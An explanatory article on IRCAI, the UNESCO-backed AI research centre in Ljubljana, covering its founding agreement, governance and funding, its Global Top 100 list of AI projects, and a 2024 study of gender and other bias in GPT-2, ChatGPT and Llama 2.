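# IRCAI: the UNESCO-backed International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana

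## How the centre was founded, who runs it and what UNESCO's backing means

The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) is based at the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI), a large public research institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia. It works on the uses of artificial intelligence in fields such as education, climate policy and gender equality. Its staff do research, advise governments, run training and publish the Global Top 100, a list of AI projects with a social or environmental purpose.

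The centre's full name ends with the words "under the auspices of UNESCO". UNESCO is the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, based in Paris. Its governing bodies are the General Conference of all member states and the smaller Executive Board, which prepares the Conference's decisions and follows them up. UNESCO grants "category 2" status to institutes that work towards its aims. These institutes may use UNESCO's name, but they are legally separate from it and their host countries fund them. Much of IRCAI's mandate refers to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in 2015, which include ending poverty and acting on climate change.

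### From an education congress to an AI centre

Slovenia first made its name at UNESCO in education. In September 2017 it hosted the second World Congress on Open Educational Resources, meaning teaching materials that anyone may use and adapt for free, and the government wanted to build on that success. The Slovenian delegation later set out the history for other EU governments in an information note, the Council of the European Union's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (2019). The Ministry of Education, Science and Sport adopted a proposal for an AI centre in May 2018. UNESCO's leadership replied favourably that November and asked for a more detailed plan. (The Slovenian press agency, in STA's *Slovenia to set up UNESCO AI centre*, dated the favourable reply to September.)

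In January 2019 UNESCO sent a technical mission to assess whether the plan was feasible. In April the Executive Board welcomed the proposal and recommended that the General Conference approve it (UNESCO, 2019). Slovenia held a seat on the Board at the time. It also asked the other EU member states for their support at the General Conference in Paris, in a note on the agenda of the education ministers' meeting of 8 November 2019.

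UNESCO's General Conference approved the centre on 25 November 2019, when it adopted resolution 55 at its sixteenth plenary meeting. The resolution and its date are in the Chinese edition of the conference's resolutions, *大会记录* (2020), and the English excerpts in UNESCO's *Records of the General Conference* give the same date for the meeting. On the Slovenian government's website, GOV.SI's *UNESCO-backed AI research centre to be built in Slovenia* gives the day as "on Monday", which was the 25th, but *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* dates the approval to 26 November.

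IRCAI's resolution was one of twelve at that session on founding category 2 institutes or centres. Others covered climate education, earthquake risk and intangible heritage. The government's statement that all 193 member states approved the centre unanimously is probably slightly overstated, since five of them, including the Philippines, had submitted no credentials for the session.

Jernej Pikalo, Slovenia's minister of education, science and sport, and Moez Chakchouk, a UNESCO assistant director-general, signed the agreement on 5 March 2020. The official gazette printed the English text with the ratification act, Uradni list RS's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020). That text gives Paris as the place of signature, but The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* places the signing in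 Ljubljana. Pikalo, by then a minister in an outgoing government, made the claim in the headline of GOV.SI's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science* (2020).

By the end of April, the government was calling the centre "fully operational" in GOV.SI's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in full swing* (2020), although parliament had not yet ratified the agreement. The centre was presumably still a group of JSI researchers working under a new name. Their work included helping to build an AI policy observatory for the OECD and developing a tool, in a week, to track the spread of the coronavirus.

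The National Assembly ratified the agreement on 9 July 2020, by 81 votes to none according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*. According to IRCAI (2020), the agreement took effect on 1 October, when the government received UNESCO's notice that all formalities were complete. The legal database entry for the act in Uradni list RS lists 2 October. Under Article 14, the agreement takes effect on the day the notice is received, which favours IRCAI's date.

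The public launch followed online on 29 and 30 March 2021. *The launch event of IRCAI*, on the government site GOV.SI, reports over 1,000 registrations from more than 50 countries, while Slovenia.si (2022), the country's promotional site, reports over 1,100 from 123 countries. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, spoke from Paris and thanked the centre's staff for leading a regional consultation on UNESCO's draft standard on AI ethics.

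### What the agreement provides

Article 4 of the 18-article agreement makes the centre independent of UNESCO and requires Slovenia to give it the autonomy it needs for its work and the legal capacity to sign contracts, go to court and own property. Under Article 11, because the centre is legally separate, UNESCO is not responsible for anything the centre does or fails to do and owes nothing on its behalf, unless the agreement expressly provides otherwise.

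Article 6 contains the centre's eight objectives:

- theoretical and applied research on AI and digital technologies;
- open solutions that help to reach the SDGs;
- policy support for UNESCO's member states on technical, legal, social and ethical problems;
- training in AI;
- wider participation in decisions about AI;
- public information and basic literacy about AI;
- measures to remove gender bias from the development and use of AI;
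- cooperation between countries, with special emphasis on an AI ecosystem in Africa.

The second objective lists eight goals on which the centre should concentrate: education (SDG 4), gender equality (5), decent work and growth (8), industry and innovation (9), reduced inequalities (10), climate action (13), peace and justice (16) and partnerships (17). The list omits poverty, hunger and health. None of the eight objectives has a numerical target, a deadline or a measure of success, so anyone judging the centre against its founding text must first decide how much progress would be enough.

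A Governing Board oversees the centre's work. Under Article 7, the Slovenian government, UNESCO's director-general, the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO and the JSI have one member each, and universities based in Slovenia have two. Up to three other member states may join. Because the National Commission is a Slovenian body, Slovenian institutions have five of the six seats, or five of nine if three other states join. UNESCO has one seat, and the agreement gives it no veto. The Board approves the centre's programmes, annual work plan and staffing table, and examines the director's annual reports and the independent audits. It must meet at least once a year, and UNESCO's director-general can ask the chair to call an extra meeting.

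Article 9 requires the Slovenian government to provide "all the resources, either financial or in kind" that the centre needs for its administration and proper functioning. These include premises, their upkeep, administrative staff and operating money, which reaches the centre through a funding arrangement with the JSI. Article 8 allows UNESCO to lend experts, exchange staff or, exceptionally, second its own staff to a joint project, but only within its existing programme and budget, and does not commit it to contributing money.

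UNESCO spends very little on the centre, but under Article 12 of the agreement it may evaluate the centre's activities at any time to see whether they contribute to UNESCO's programme and comply with the agreement. Before a renewal, UNESCO must evaluate the centre, at the host country's or the centre's expense, and send the report to the Slovenian government. The agreement does not require the report to be published.

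Article 13 lets the centre put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its title and use the UNESCO logo on letterheads, documents and web pages, on conditions set by UNESCO's governing bodies. The first term was six years. Under Article 15 the parties can renew by common agreement, once the director-general has assessed the centre and the Executive Board has commented on the results. Under Article 16 either side can end the agreement without giving reasons, and the termination takes effect within 30 days of notice.

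"UNESCO-backed" has a fairly narrow meaning here. UNESCO examined the plan before allowing the centre to use its name, is represented on the board, and can evaluate the centre or withdraw. It does not fund the centre, run it or take responsibility for its mistakes. No article of the agreement requires UNESCO to check a study or a ranking before the centre publishes it. The logo on a publication is proof of the centre's status, but readers still need to judge the publication on its own merits.

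### The unit behind the name, and its money

Slovenia created the centre by converting an existing JSI unit, but the sources disagree about which one. The Slovenian delegation's note of October 2019 named the Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies. Six months earlier, *Slovenia to establish international AI research centre with UNESCO backing* (2019), from the news service Science|Business, had named the department of intelligent systems. The delegation's version is more convincing because it is later and comes from the government that made the proposal. Mitja Jermol's role also supports it, since he headed the knowledge transfer unit, explained the new centre to the press in March 2020 and is now its deputy head.

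This doubt also affects the one budget figure from that period. Science|Business reported that the centre would keep its existing research staff and funding structure, with around €500,000 a year from national and EU funds for basic operations and research. The article's wording attributes this sum to the whole JSI, but it is implausibly small for an institute of that size, so it was probably the unit's. If the article named the wrong unit, the figure may also be for the wrong unit. It also predates the centre, so it is a rough guide to the starting scale rather than IRCAI's budget.

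Slovenia's share of the costs is also less clear than Article 9 suggests. IRCAI described itself in November 2020 as "partially directly funded" by the state, and The Slovenia Times had reported that spring that the centre would have to raise some of its own money. These accounts are all compatible if the state covers the running costs and the centre raises money for its projects, some of it from the EU and Amazon. Neither the agreement nor the announcements give a figure for the state's share.

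The centre was also meant to become independent of the JSI. According to GOV.SI, Jermol expected the institute to host it at first and the centre to operate on its own after about two years, which would have been in 2022. In May 2026 the centre still had the institute's address, and the JSI's director, Leon Cizelj, described it as an important part of the institute's research environment. IRCAI's staff list, *Team*, shows JSI e-mail addresses for 22 of its 23 people. The list covers roles from research to design and multimedia production and does not show who works full time, so the centre may be smaller than the head count suggests.

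### Who runs it and how it divides its work

John Shawe-Taylor, the director, is a computer scientist who specialises in machine learning. He is best known for work on kernel methods, which find patterns in data by measuring how similar pairs of examples are. With Nello Cristianini he wrote *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (2000), a textbook on what was then one of the leading techniques for teaching computers to classify things. He was already director at the launch in 2021, where he presented the centre's first results and asked outsiders to join its projects.

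Jermol, his deputy, links the centre to the JSI unit it grew out of. Davor Orlić is chief operations officer, and João Pita Costa heads research. Wayne Holmes holds a UNESCO Chair in the ethics of AI and education. The centre celebrated the chair's first anniversary in May 2026 with Seoul National University, where his co-chair, Kyungmee Lee, is based.

In March 2020 Jermol described two pillars: research on AI in its wider social setting, and the use of AI to address global problems. By May 2026 there were six, according to IRCAI's account of its sixth-anniversary event (2026). The event programme, IRCAI's *UNESCO Chair celebration and launch* (2026), lists presenters for five of them: Tanja Zdolšek Draksler for the AI Academy, Pita Costa for Science and Development, Mihajela Črnko for International Engagement and Policy Work, Orlić for AI Entrepreneurship and Impact, and Matej Kovačič and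 Anja Polajnar for Infrastructure and Digital Platforms. The sixth, Outreach, had no slot of its own and may be more a shared service than a separate line of work.

### The renewal of 2026

The first six-year term, counted from October 2020, was due to end in October 2026. At the anniversary event that May, Cizelj spoke of an eight-year extension of the UNESCO status and called it an important recognition for Slovenia. Jermol's talk was titled "IRCAI's Successful UNESCO Evaluation and Renewal as a Category 2 Centre".

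Both statements come from people with a stake in the centre. Under the agreement, a renewal should have produced an evaluation and comments from the Executive Board. Web searches turn up neither, though UNESCO's document archive may hold them. Other category 2 centres have been more open. IRCI (2015), a Japanese centre for intangible cultural heritage, announced in August 2015 that its evaluation was on UNESCO's website, three months after the evaluator had submitted it. In *Assessment of the performance of the International Training Centre for Operational Oceanography*, D'Adamo, an outside consultant, reviewed the Hyderabad centre against eight parameters from UNESCO's 2019 strategy for category 2 centres and recommended renewal.

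A comparable document for IRCAI would show which of the eight objectives the evaluator thought the centre had met, and on what evidence. Without one, the extension is good evidence that UNESCO and Slovenia wanted to continue, but much weaker evidence of how well the centre did in its first six years, and the description "successful" comes from IRCAI itself.

### The first such centre, and for a while the only one

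GOV.SI called IRCAI the first global centre for AI under UNESCO's auspices. In November 2020 IRCAI described itself as the only category 2 centre directly focused on AI. Azoulay said at the launch that none of UNESCO's many centres yet dealt with the subject. Her remark is strong confirmation because she headed the organisation that grants the status.

It held for less than three years after the launch. At its 42nd session, in 2023, the General Conference gave category 2 status to the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh, as the Saudi Gazette reported. The Saudi cabinet had approved the centre on 25 July of that year. Its remit overlaps heavily with IRCAI's and covers AI research, awareness of AI ethics, policy advice and capacity building, and international work for the common good. ICAIRE also invokes the SDGs, but it emphasises the Arab countries of the Middle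 East, while IRCAI's agreement singles out Africa. The Riyadh centre began with its own legal personality and with financial and administrative independence, which IRCAI's founders had only planned for later.

There may be a third such centre, called AI Movement. A Saudi press release from September 2024, carried by the news agency ANI, lists it with ICAIRE and IRCAI as "the three UNESCO Category 2 Centers" and mentions a panel at the Global AI Summit with representatives of all three. IRCAI can still call itself the first, but it has not been the only one since 2023.

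## The Global Top 100: how AI projects are chosen and what the lists show

In 2021, its first full year, IRCAI put out an open call for AI projects that serve the SDGs and turned the responses into a list, the Global Top 100. In its announcement of the first results, *Top 100*, IRCAI said the list was meant to help entrepreneurs and researchers who "might not otherwise gain visibility in global markets". Two more editions have followed. Applicants supplied most of the information about the listed projects, so the lists are better evidence of what people are building than of whether it works.

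### From application to grade

Companies, public agencies, universities and charities can apply with anything from a prototype to a finished product. Outsiders can also nominate a project, according to IRCAI's *Top 100*, the 2025 call page, though in practice the nominator may be an insider. NASA Harvest, which uses satellite data to support farming and food security, made the 2021 list after its Africa lead, Catherine Nakalembe, nominated it, according to the University of Maryland's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence Top 100*.

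Applicants describe their tool, choose the SDGs it serves, list relevant research and tick what they need, such as funding or mentoring. They can also link to their code, as a little over a quarter did in 2022. Members of IRCAI's scientific committees, its journal's editorial board and its Business and Impact Council then review the applications. Each project receives a grade of outstanding, excellent, promising or early-stage, based on its combined score and its technical and business maturity. IRCAI makes the final decision. The published procedure does not include testing the software or visiting the project.

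The 2022 reviewers used four criteria, which Clarke De la Cerda, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *IRCAI Global Top 100 Report 2022*, set out:

- AI and science: how much the project depends on AI, and whether a proof of concept or research paper shows its potential;
- SDG impact: whether the project measurably advances the goals it names, or provides systems that do;
- business: market need, the sustainability of the product and the quality of the team;
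- ethics: transparency, privacy and accountability, or the technical and environmental sustainability of the AI model.

*Top 100 2025* (Orlic and Polajnar, 2026) repeats these criteria almost word for word and describes a revised framework that put more emphasis on transferability, transparency, accountability and measuring SDG impact. The 2025 call also asked for the potential to reach tangible results by the end of that year. IRCAI then moved the deadline from 1 October to 15 November, which left late applicants about six weeks to produce results. None of the published versions gives weights or cut-off scores, so it is hard to tell whether the revision changed which projects were selected.

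IRCAI's own analysts were quite critical of how applicants addressed ethics. Evans, Preziuso and Orlic (2022), in *IRCAI Global Top 100 Report 2021*, found that relatively few explained how their systems handled privacy, transparency or accountability, and that fewer still seemed aware of the risks. A year later, Clarke De la Cerda and colleagues again found that only a few projects showed proper knowledge of AI ethics. The 2025 call nonetheless offered selected projects a badge to affirm their "commitment to ethical, impactful AI". IRCAI reports stronger ethical practice in the 2025 cohort, but its announcement includes no figures on this.

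### Three editions in five years

The results page has entries for only 2021, 2022 and 2025, although Orlic and Polajnar write that IRCAI issues the call each year. When the latest edition opened for submissions, IRCAI (2025) called it the third. IRCAI billed an online event in May 2023 as the launch of a 2023 call, according to its *World Series events on AI*, but no list for that year appeared.

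The table combines the published reports with a count of the entries on IRCAI's results page as of 10 February 2026, when the centre announced the 2025 results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Excellent | 13 | 20 | 36 |
| Promising | 53 | 21 | 17 |
| Early-stage | 32 | 48 | 19 |
| All entries | 108 | 99 | 86 |
| Countries | 34 | 45 | 36 |
| Entries from Africa | 7 | 20 | 23 |
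| Outstanding entries from Africa | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The 2021 country figure comes from IRCAI (2022), though the following year's report implies 33. The 2025 figure is counted from the listed entries, with Hong Kong counted separately. IRCAI says only that applicants came from over 30 countries.

The centre has published no application total for any edition, but the regional breakdown in the 2022 report suggests there were 110 that year. The report puts Africa's share of applications at 22.7%, Asia's at 21.8%, Europe's at 38.2% and North America's at 17.3%, which match 25, 24, 42 and 19 applications out of 110. If that is right, 99 of the 110 applications, or 90%, made the list. A place on the list would then be weak evidence of quality, although the top grade, with ten projects, was much harder to get. The ethics criterion would also have kept very few projects out.

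The 2025 Global Top 100 has only 86 entries. Orlic and Polajnar report more and better proposals than before but give no numbers. The reviewers may have been stricter about which projects they admitted. They rated 58% of the entries outstanding or excellent, up from 30% in 2022 and 21% in 2021. IRCAI attributes the increase to more mature projects. Easier grading would have the same effect, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without published scores.

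Projects that entered more than once give some idea of how consistent the grades are. Briink, a German company whose software extracts sustainability data from company documents, rose from promising to excellent to outstanding over the three editions, as one would hope of a growing business. The Estonian Investment Agency's automation project was graded early-stage every time. But Amy.app, a New Zealand education tool, fell from excellent in 2021 to early-stage in 2022. A project does not normally become less mature in a year, so either the standard changed or different reviewers judged it differently.

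### Africa and the SDGs in the results

IRCAI's *Top 100* (2026) presents 12 projects as outstanding. They include a Canadian system that finds whales in satellite images, a German smartphone app that detects malnutrition in young children from video, and an assistant for factory machinery. Two more projects, OpenProf from Slovenia and Zindi, were also graded outstanding but appear among the special mentions.

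Four of the 12 projects are African. Two are from Kenya. M-Situ detects the sounds of illegal logging, and Ishara AI translates between Kenyan Sign Language, text and speech. Nigeria's uLearn produces science and mathematics lessons in indigenous languages, and Morocco's ToumAI builds voice services for African languages and dialects. No project based in Africa had reached the top grade before. The 2022 winners included a tool that identifies 517 African languages, but its entry came from Canada.

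IRCAI's founding agreement gives special emphasis to Africa, and African entries rose from 6% of the list in 2021 to 27% in 2025. The 2025 list has 23 African entries from only seven countries. Seven of the 23 are from Morocco, and nine are early-stage. Germany has the most entries of any country, with 12. The rise shows that the call now reaches African developers much better than it did, but it is weak evidence that IRCAI has helped to build an AI ecosystem there, because these teams had their projects before they applied.

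The results page does not list the SDGs for each project, so counting them for 2025 would mean going through the individual entries. In 2022, 45% of projects claimed to serve SDG 9 (industry and innovation), while 8% claimed SDG 6 (clean water) and 9% SDG 2 (zero hunger). Applicants choose the goals themselves, and about 40% of the 2022 projects claimed four or more. Evans and colleagues had suspected "shoe-horning" in the first edition, with some teams building a product first and looking for matching goals afterwards. Clarke De la Cerda and colleagues considered this a minor and shrinking problem, even though the share of projects claiming four or more goals had risen from 36%.

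IRCAI's own summaries also need careful reading. In its 2025 launch announcement, IRCAI reported that African participation rose by 17% in 2022, but the increase was 17 percentage points, from about 5% to 23%. It also described 38% of the selected projects as women-led, whereas in the report's chart 38% is the share of women among founding members.

### M-Situ: a forest alarm with conflicting results

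M-Situ fixes solar-powered sensors to trees. They record sound, temperature, humidity and air quality over a radius of one to three kilometres and send the data to the cloud. Machine-learning models then check the data for chainsaw sounds, wildfire gases or signs of charcoal burning. Rangers and local people receive an alert by text message or on a web dashboard within ten seconds of a detection. The company has been piloting the system with the Kenya Forest Service in Ngong Forest, near Nairobi.

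Listening for logging is a credible idea. Climate Change AI's *Curbing Illegal Logging Patterns using Sound-Based Detection Techniques* describes a separate $139,500 project that does the same in Kenyan forests, with researchers from Strathmore University and the Kenya Forestry Research Institute. It is less clear whether M-Situ's sensors have reduced logging. The company's profile in IRCAI's *Top 100 Outstanding Projects 2025* (2026) reports 24% fewer logging incidents than in the same period a year earlier and detection 85% faster than by manual patrols, but both figures come from M-Situ.

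Other accounts of the same pilot disagree. Active Sustainability's *Can AI “Made In Africa” help Kenya fight deforestation?* reports a 47% fall in illegal logging and a protected area of 1,500 hectares, without a source for either figure. Africa Solutions Media Hub (2026) reported about eight hectares in August. The two figures may measure different things, since a single sensor with a one-kilometre range covers over 300 hectares. Eight hectares could be the forest that rangers saved after an alert, and 1,500 the area within the sensors' range. The media hub still described the system as a pilot, four months after IRCAI had called it "commercially active".

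A before-and-after comparison in one forest would be hard to interpret even if the figures matched. In October 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that reforms at the Forest Service had cut illegal logging by 90% in two years, according to People Daily's *Kenya Forest reforms has reduced illegal logging by 90 per cent* (2024). His claim about his own reforms may well be inflated, but if logging was falling across the country, some of the drop in Ngong would have happened without any sensors. A comparison with similar, unmonitored forest would help to separate the sensors' effect from the national trend.

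The evidence that M-Situ gave IRCAI does not settle this. In *M-Situ*, the project's entry on IRCAI's website, the company cites Forest Service technical reports that it says validate the pilot, but gives no titles or links. It also cites a submission to MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, as recognition of its work, but that page, MIT Solve's *M-Situ*, is the company's own application for support. In the application, M-Situ planned to track forest cover against a baseline by remote sensing, which would be much better evidence than incident counts. Neither the IRCAI entry nor the August news report includes results from that work.

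By contrast, the IRCAI website's entry for a Greek project that maps wildfire scars links to open code and a journal paper, so other researchers can check the method. The reviewers rated the project excellent, one grade below M-Situ. They may have had good reasons, such as M-Situ's potential to expand, but the grades do not rank projects by how well they have documented their claims.

### Climate Policy Radar: a working tool with an uncertain effect

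Climate Policy Radar is a British non-profit that collects the world's climate laws and policies in open databases. Its AI tools classify the documents and help people search them. IRCAI rated the project excellent in its 2022 list, as Climate Policy Radar announced on its website, and outstanding in its 2025 list. IRCAI's 2022 report attributed the project to Data Science Nigeria, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying link leads to Climate Policy Radar.

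It is easier to check than M-Situ, because anyone can search the database and see whether it works and is useful to a reader of climate law. Its effect on the climate is much harder to establish. The organisation points out that the laws it covers bear on almost all the SDGs, but that is true of climate law in general, whether or not anyone uses the database. Crediting it with progress on SDG 13 would require cases in which officials or campaigners used it and a policy changed as a result. In its announcement, IRCAI cites no such cases and does not explain the higher grade.

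### What a place on the list brings

IRCAI's strongest argument for the list is publicity. In 2022, 72% of applicants said they needed public exposure and 74% said they needed funding. Outstanding projects from the first two editions got some exposure at online UN side events in 2022 and 2023, where they had three minutes each. Tawfik Jelassi, a UNESCO assistant director-general, was also on the programme.

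IRCAI has offered more practical help from the start. It promised training, advice and mentoring to the ten outstanding projects of 2021, and described them as the first intake of an accelerator it would set up in 2022. The 2025 edition, with support from Amazon Web Services, added six months of matchmaking with investors, donors, government agencies and research partners. This was planned for October 2025 to March 2026, but IRCAI did not name the projects until February, when most of that period had passed. In the February announcement, IRCAI again offered help with growth but named no investment or contract that had come of it. M-Situ received 5 million Kenyan shillings, but from a Kenyan foundation programme for young innovators.

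Zindi, a data science competition platform with over 90,000 learners, was graded outstanding and has also run a challenge jointly with IRCAI. It may well deserve the grade, but neither the 2025 call nor the method sections of the two reports contain a rule on conflicts of interest, such as requiring reviewers to declare ties to applicants. Publishing a short rule would protect everyone involved, including Zindi.

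Most outside attention to the list has so far been publicity from the listed projects and their institutions. Aix-Marseille University's *IRCAI Global Top 100 Report 2022* is a catalogue summary that repeats the report's findings without testing them. There seems to be no independent study of the list or of what happened to its earlier winners.

People also tend to inflate the list's name when they repeat it. Africa Solutions Media Hub, for example, placed M-Situ among "UNESCO's Top 100 AI Innovations globally". UNESCO helped with the evaluation framework that IRCAI launched in 2022, but IRCAI chooses the projects.

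## Studies and policy work: gender bias, AI ethics and the 2026 research agenda

IRCAI has helped to run experiments, though it does not test the projects it grades for the Global Top 100. The most prominent experiments tested for bias against women and girls in large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. UNESCO and IRCAI published the results in *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024) on 8 March, International Women's Day. Removing gender bias from AI is one of the centre's founding objectives.

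Six of the 19 authors, including Shawe-Taylor, Orlić and Holmes, give IRCAI as an affiliation, and ten give University College London. The EU's research programme helped fund the study. GCG, an organisation that contributed to it, says that IRCAI led the work. UNESCO's own position is ambiguous. According to a disclaimer at the front, the opinions are the authors' and do not commit UNESCO, yet every set of recommendations appears under the words "UNESCO calls on".

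### What the gender-bias study tested

The study combines several tests, which the researchers ran on different models. One measured associations between words. Language models represent a word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan turned this into a test of bias in 2017. In the career version, each name *w* gets a score:

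*s(w)* = average similarity of *w* to the career words − average similarity of *w* to the family words

A high score means the name is closer to words such as "salary" and "executive" than to "home" and "children". The size of the bias is the average score of the male names minus the average score of the female names, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. To check whether chance could explain the gap, researchers repeatedly shuffle the names between the two groups and count how often a random split gives a gap as large as the real one.

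The test showed a strong, significant link between male names and careers and between female names and family. It showed no significant link between gender and science subjects, although earlier tests had shown one in people and older models. The test used Ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors and does not generate text. Ada-002 is not one of the three models the study is known for, which are OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2.

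The researchers tested those three with a sentence-completion method that Sheng and colleagues published in 2019. They gave each model the start of a sentence about a person, let it write the rest, and rated the "regard" of the whole sentence, meaning how much respect it gives its subject. For example, Llama 2 once completed "The woman was regarded as" with "the property of her husband", which counts as negative regard. "The woman made a living as a well-respected engineer" would count as positive. Repeating this many times with subjects who differ in gender, race or sexuality gives the share of negative sentences for each group.

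Llama 2 generated negative content about gay people in about 70% of cases and GPT-2 in about 60%. Llama 2 also generated sexist or misogynistic sentences about 20% of the time. ChatGPT's sentences were positive or neutral in over 80% of cases for every group.

GPT-2 and Llama 2 also completed sentences about the jobs of British and Zulu men and women. The models gave British men jobs such as driver, bank clerk and teacher. About 30% of the texts about British women gave them stereotypical or disreputable jobs such as model, waitress or prostitute. Zulu women were mostly servants, cooks and housekeepers. Both models' texts were more repetitive for Zulu people than for British people, and for women than for men within each nationality. The researchers suggest that the training text contained less about these groups.

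For the last test, the researchers had Llama 2 Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, write 1,000 stories each about boys, girls, men and women. They then looked for words that were unusually common in each set. Stories about boys mentioned treasure, the sea and towns more often, while stories about girls mentioned magic, gardens and villages more often. Husbands appeared more often in stories about women than wives did in stories about men.

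Adding nationalities to the prompts, as in "Afghan woman" or "Uzbekistani boy", gave more mixed results. Stories set in poorer regions focused on hardship, labour and family, and those about women often involved weaving. But the stories about these women contained more words about study and careers than stories without a nationality, so the pattern is hard to describe as a simple stereotype.

### How far the results reach

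The researchers state only one sample size, the 1,000 stories per group. Without the others, readers cannot tell which differences are real. For example, Llama 2 and GPT-2 differ by ten percentage points on gay subjects. If each model produced 100 completions, the margin of error on that gap would be about 13 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, the margin would be about four points and the gap would be convincing.

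The meaning of the 20% figure is also unclear. The executive summary applies it to prompts that mention a person's gender, while the main text applies it to prompts that mention gender along with sexual identity. Readers also need the rate of negative sentences about straight people or men for comparison, but it appears only in a chart.

The wording of the prompts matters too. "The woman was regarded as the property of her husband" is offensive if it expresses the writer's view, but it also fairly describes marriage law in much of the past. A past-tense prompt about how others regarded someone invites this kind of answer. The test measures what a model tends to write after certain openings, and some of the negative sentences may report prejudice rather than express it. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since Llama 2 also wrote that "the gay person was regarded as a freak".

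ChatGPT probably scored better because its developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers train it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. GPT-2 and the basic Llama 2 had not had this training. The researchers conclude that it reduces bias, at least against gay people, and they are probably right. But ChatGPT also differed from the other two in size and training text. The researchers could have isolated the effect much better by comparing the basic Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, which had been trained with human feedback but which they used only for the stories.

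They also acknowledge that their tests can confirm bias but can't rule it out, that the models may have seen the prompts during training, and that most such testing is in English, so worse biases in less common languages could go unnoticed.

IRCAI was less careful in publicising the work. Neither the executive summary nor IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024) mentions that the science test found no significant bias or that ChatGPT did well. The announcement also attributes the word associations to GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2, none of which was given the word-association test. The news agency AFP's story, which NDTV published as *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO*, did report that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was less biased than GPT-2 and Llama 2.

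The study is now mainly of historical interest because all three models are several generations old. Their percentages are no guide to how biased a current assistant is. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, five years before the results came out. It was a sensible baseline because Sheng's team had tested it with the same method, but the executive summary was wrong to count it among "state-of-the-art language models". A new study would do better to test tasks in which bias could deny someone a job or a loan, such as sorting applications, than to repeat the sentence completions.

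Some of the recommendations follow from the experiments. Since models differed so much, it makes sense to ask developers to audit them for bias before and after release. The call for governments to require open-source models in sensitive uses has much weaker support. The researchers rightly argue that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults, as they did in this study. However, the two open models also produced the worst sentences, and anyone can build a product on an open model without adding the training that made ChatGPT more respectful. The study did not test whether scrutiny makes open models less biased over time.

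### IRCAI's part in UNESCO's standard on AI ethics

The study quotes UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding standard that member states adopted in November 2021, to support its call for developers to avoid discrimination. Gender is one of the Recommendation's eleven areas for policy action (UNESCO, 2021). IRCAI's first job for UNESCO was to help draft the Recommendation.

UNESCO appointed an expert group in March 2020, and the group had a first version of the recommendation ready by early May. UNESCO says that from June to August it collected more than 800 responses online and held virtual regional meetings with host countries and institutions. In the last week of July, before its founding agreement was in force, IRCAI hosted the meeting for Group II, UNESCO's group of central and eastern European states. IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* lists its partners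 as the Slovenian education ministry, the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO and UNESCO's headquarters. STA reported that UNESCO had invited 23 countries besides Slovenia to nominate experts.

In its *AI and Ethics*, IRCAI claims that it contributed to the drafting by hosting the consultation, preparing the report and helping to synthesise the feedback from other regions. Azoulay's thanks at the 2021 launch support the claim about hosting, and according to the government's paraphrase on GOV.SI, she also described IRCAI's role in the drafting as important. The other two claims rest on IRCAI's own account. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a working document for the drafters, lists IRCAI among its abbreviations, but that entry doesn't show what the centre contributed.

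Any influence on the wording would be very hard to trace. The expert group revised the text after the regional meetings and sent it to member states in September 2020. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that 48 member states and two observers replied with comments, including specific proposed changes. The secretariat spent January and February 2021 working through them. An idea from the July meeting that appears in the final text may also have come from another region or from a government.

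IRCAI also says that UNESCO's expert group on implementing the Recommendation asked for its support. The request is a sign of trust but doesn't yet show results. A more tangible product is a brochure on the Recommendation, which the UNESCO commissions of Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia published in English and German with IRCAI's support. IRCAI later released the design file to the public, presumably so that other countries could make their own versions.

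### Advice to governments, forums and a journal

Policy support is another of IRCAI's founding objectives, and its most specific work of this kind has been in Georgia, one of the countries UNESCO invited to the 2020 consultation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, published a profile of Georgia's digital innovation that IRCAI's experts helped prepare. The profile focuses on the opportunities and difficulties of AI in the country. Its publication shows that another UN agency found IRCAI's expertise useful. Whether the profile helped Georgia depends on what the government did next, such as changing a law or funding a programme that the profile suggested.

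IRCAI also takes part in the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, a series of international meetings on how to put ethical principles into practice. Slovenia hosted the second forum at Brdo, near Kranj, on 5 and 6 February 2024 (UNESCO, *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Twelve papers received awards at the third, in 2025, and UNESCO later published the proceedings. The announcement of the 2026 forum on IRCAI's website lists the centre alongside UNESCO, which suggests that IRCAI helped to organise the event.

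On 17 April 2026 IRCAI attended an informal, invitation-only UNESCO consultation in Paris to prepare for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly had set up the Dialogue so that governments, companies, researchers and others could discuss international cooperation on AI. Its first session was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and a second is planned for New York in 2027.

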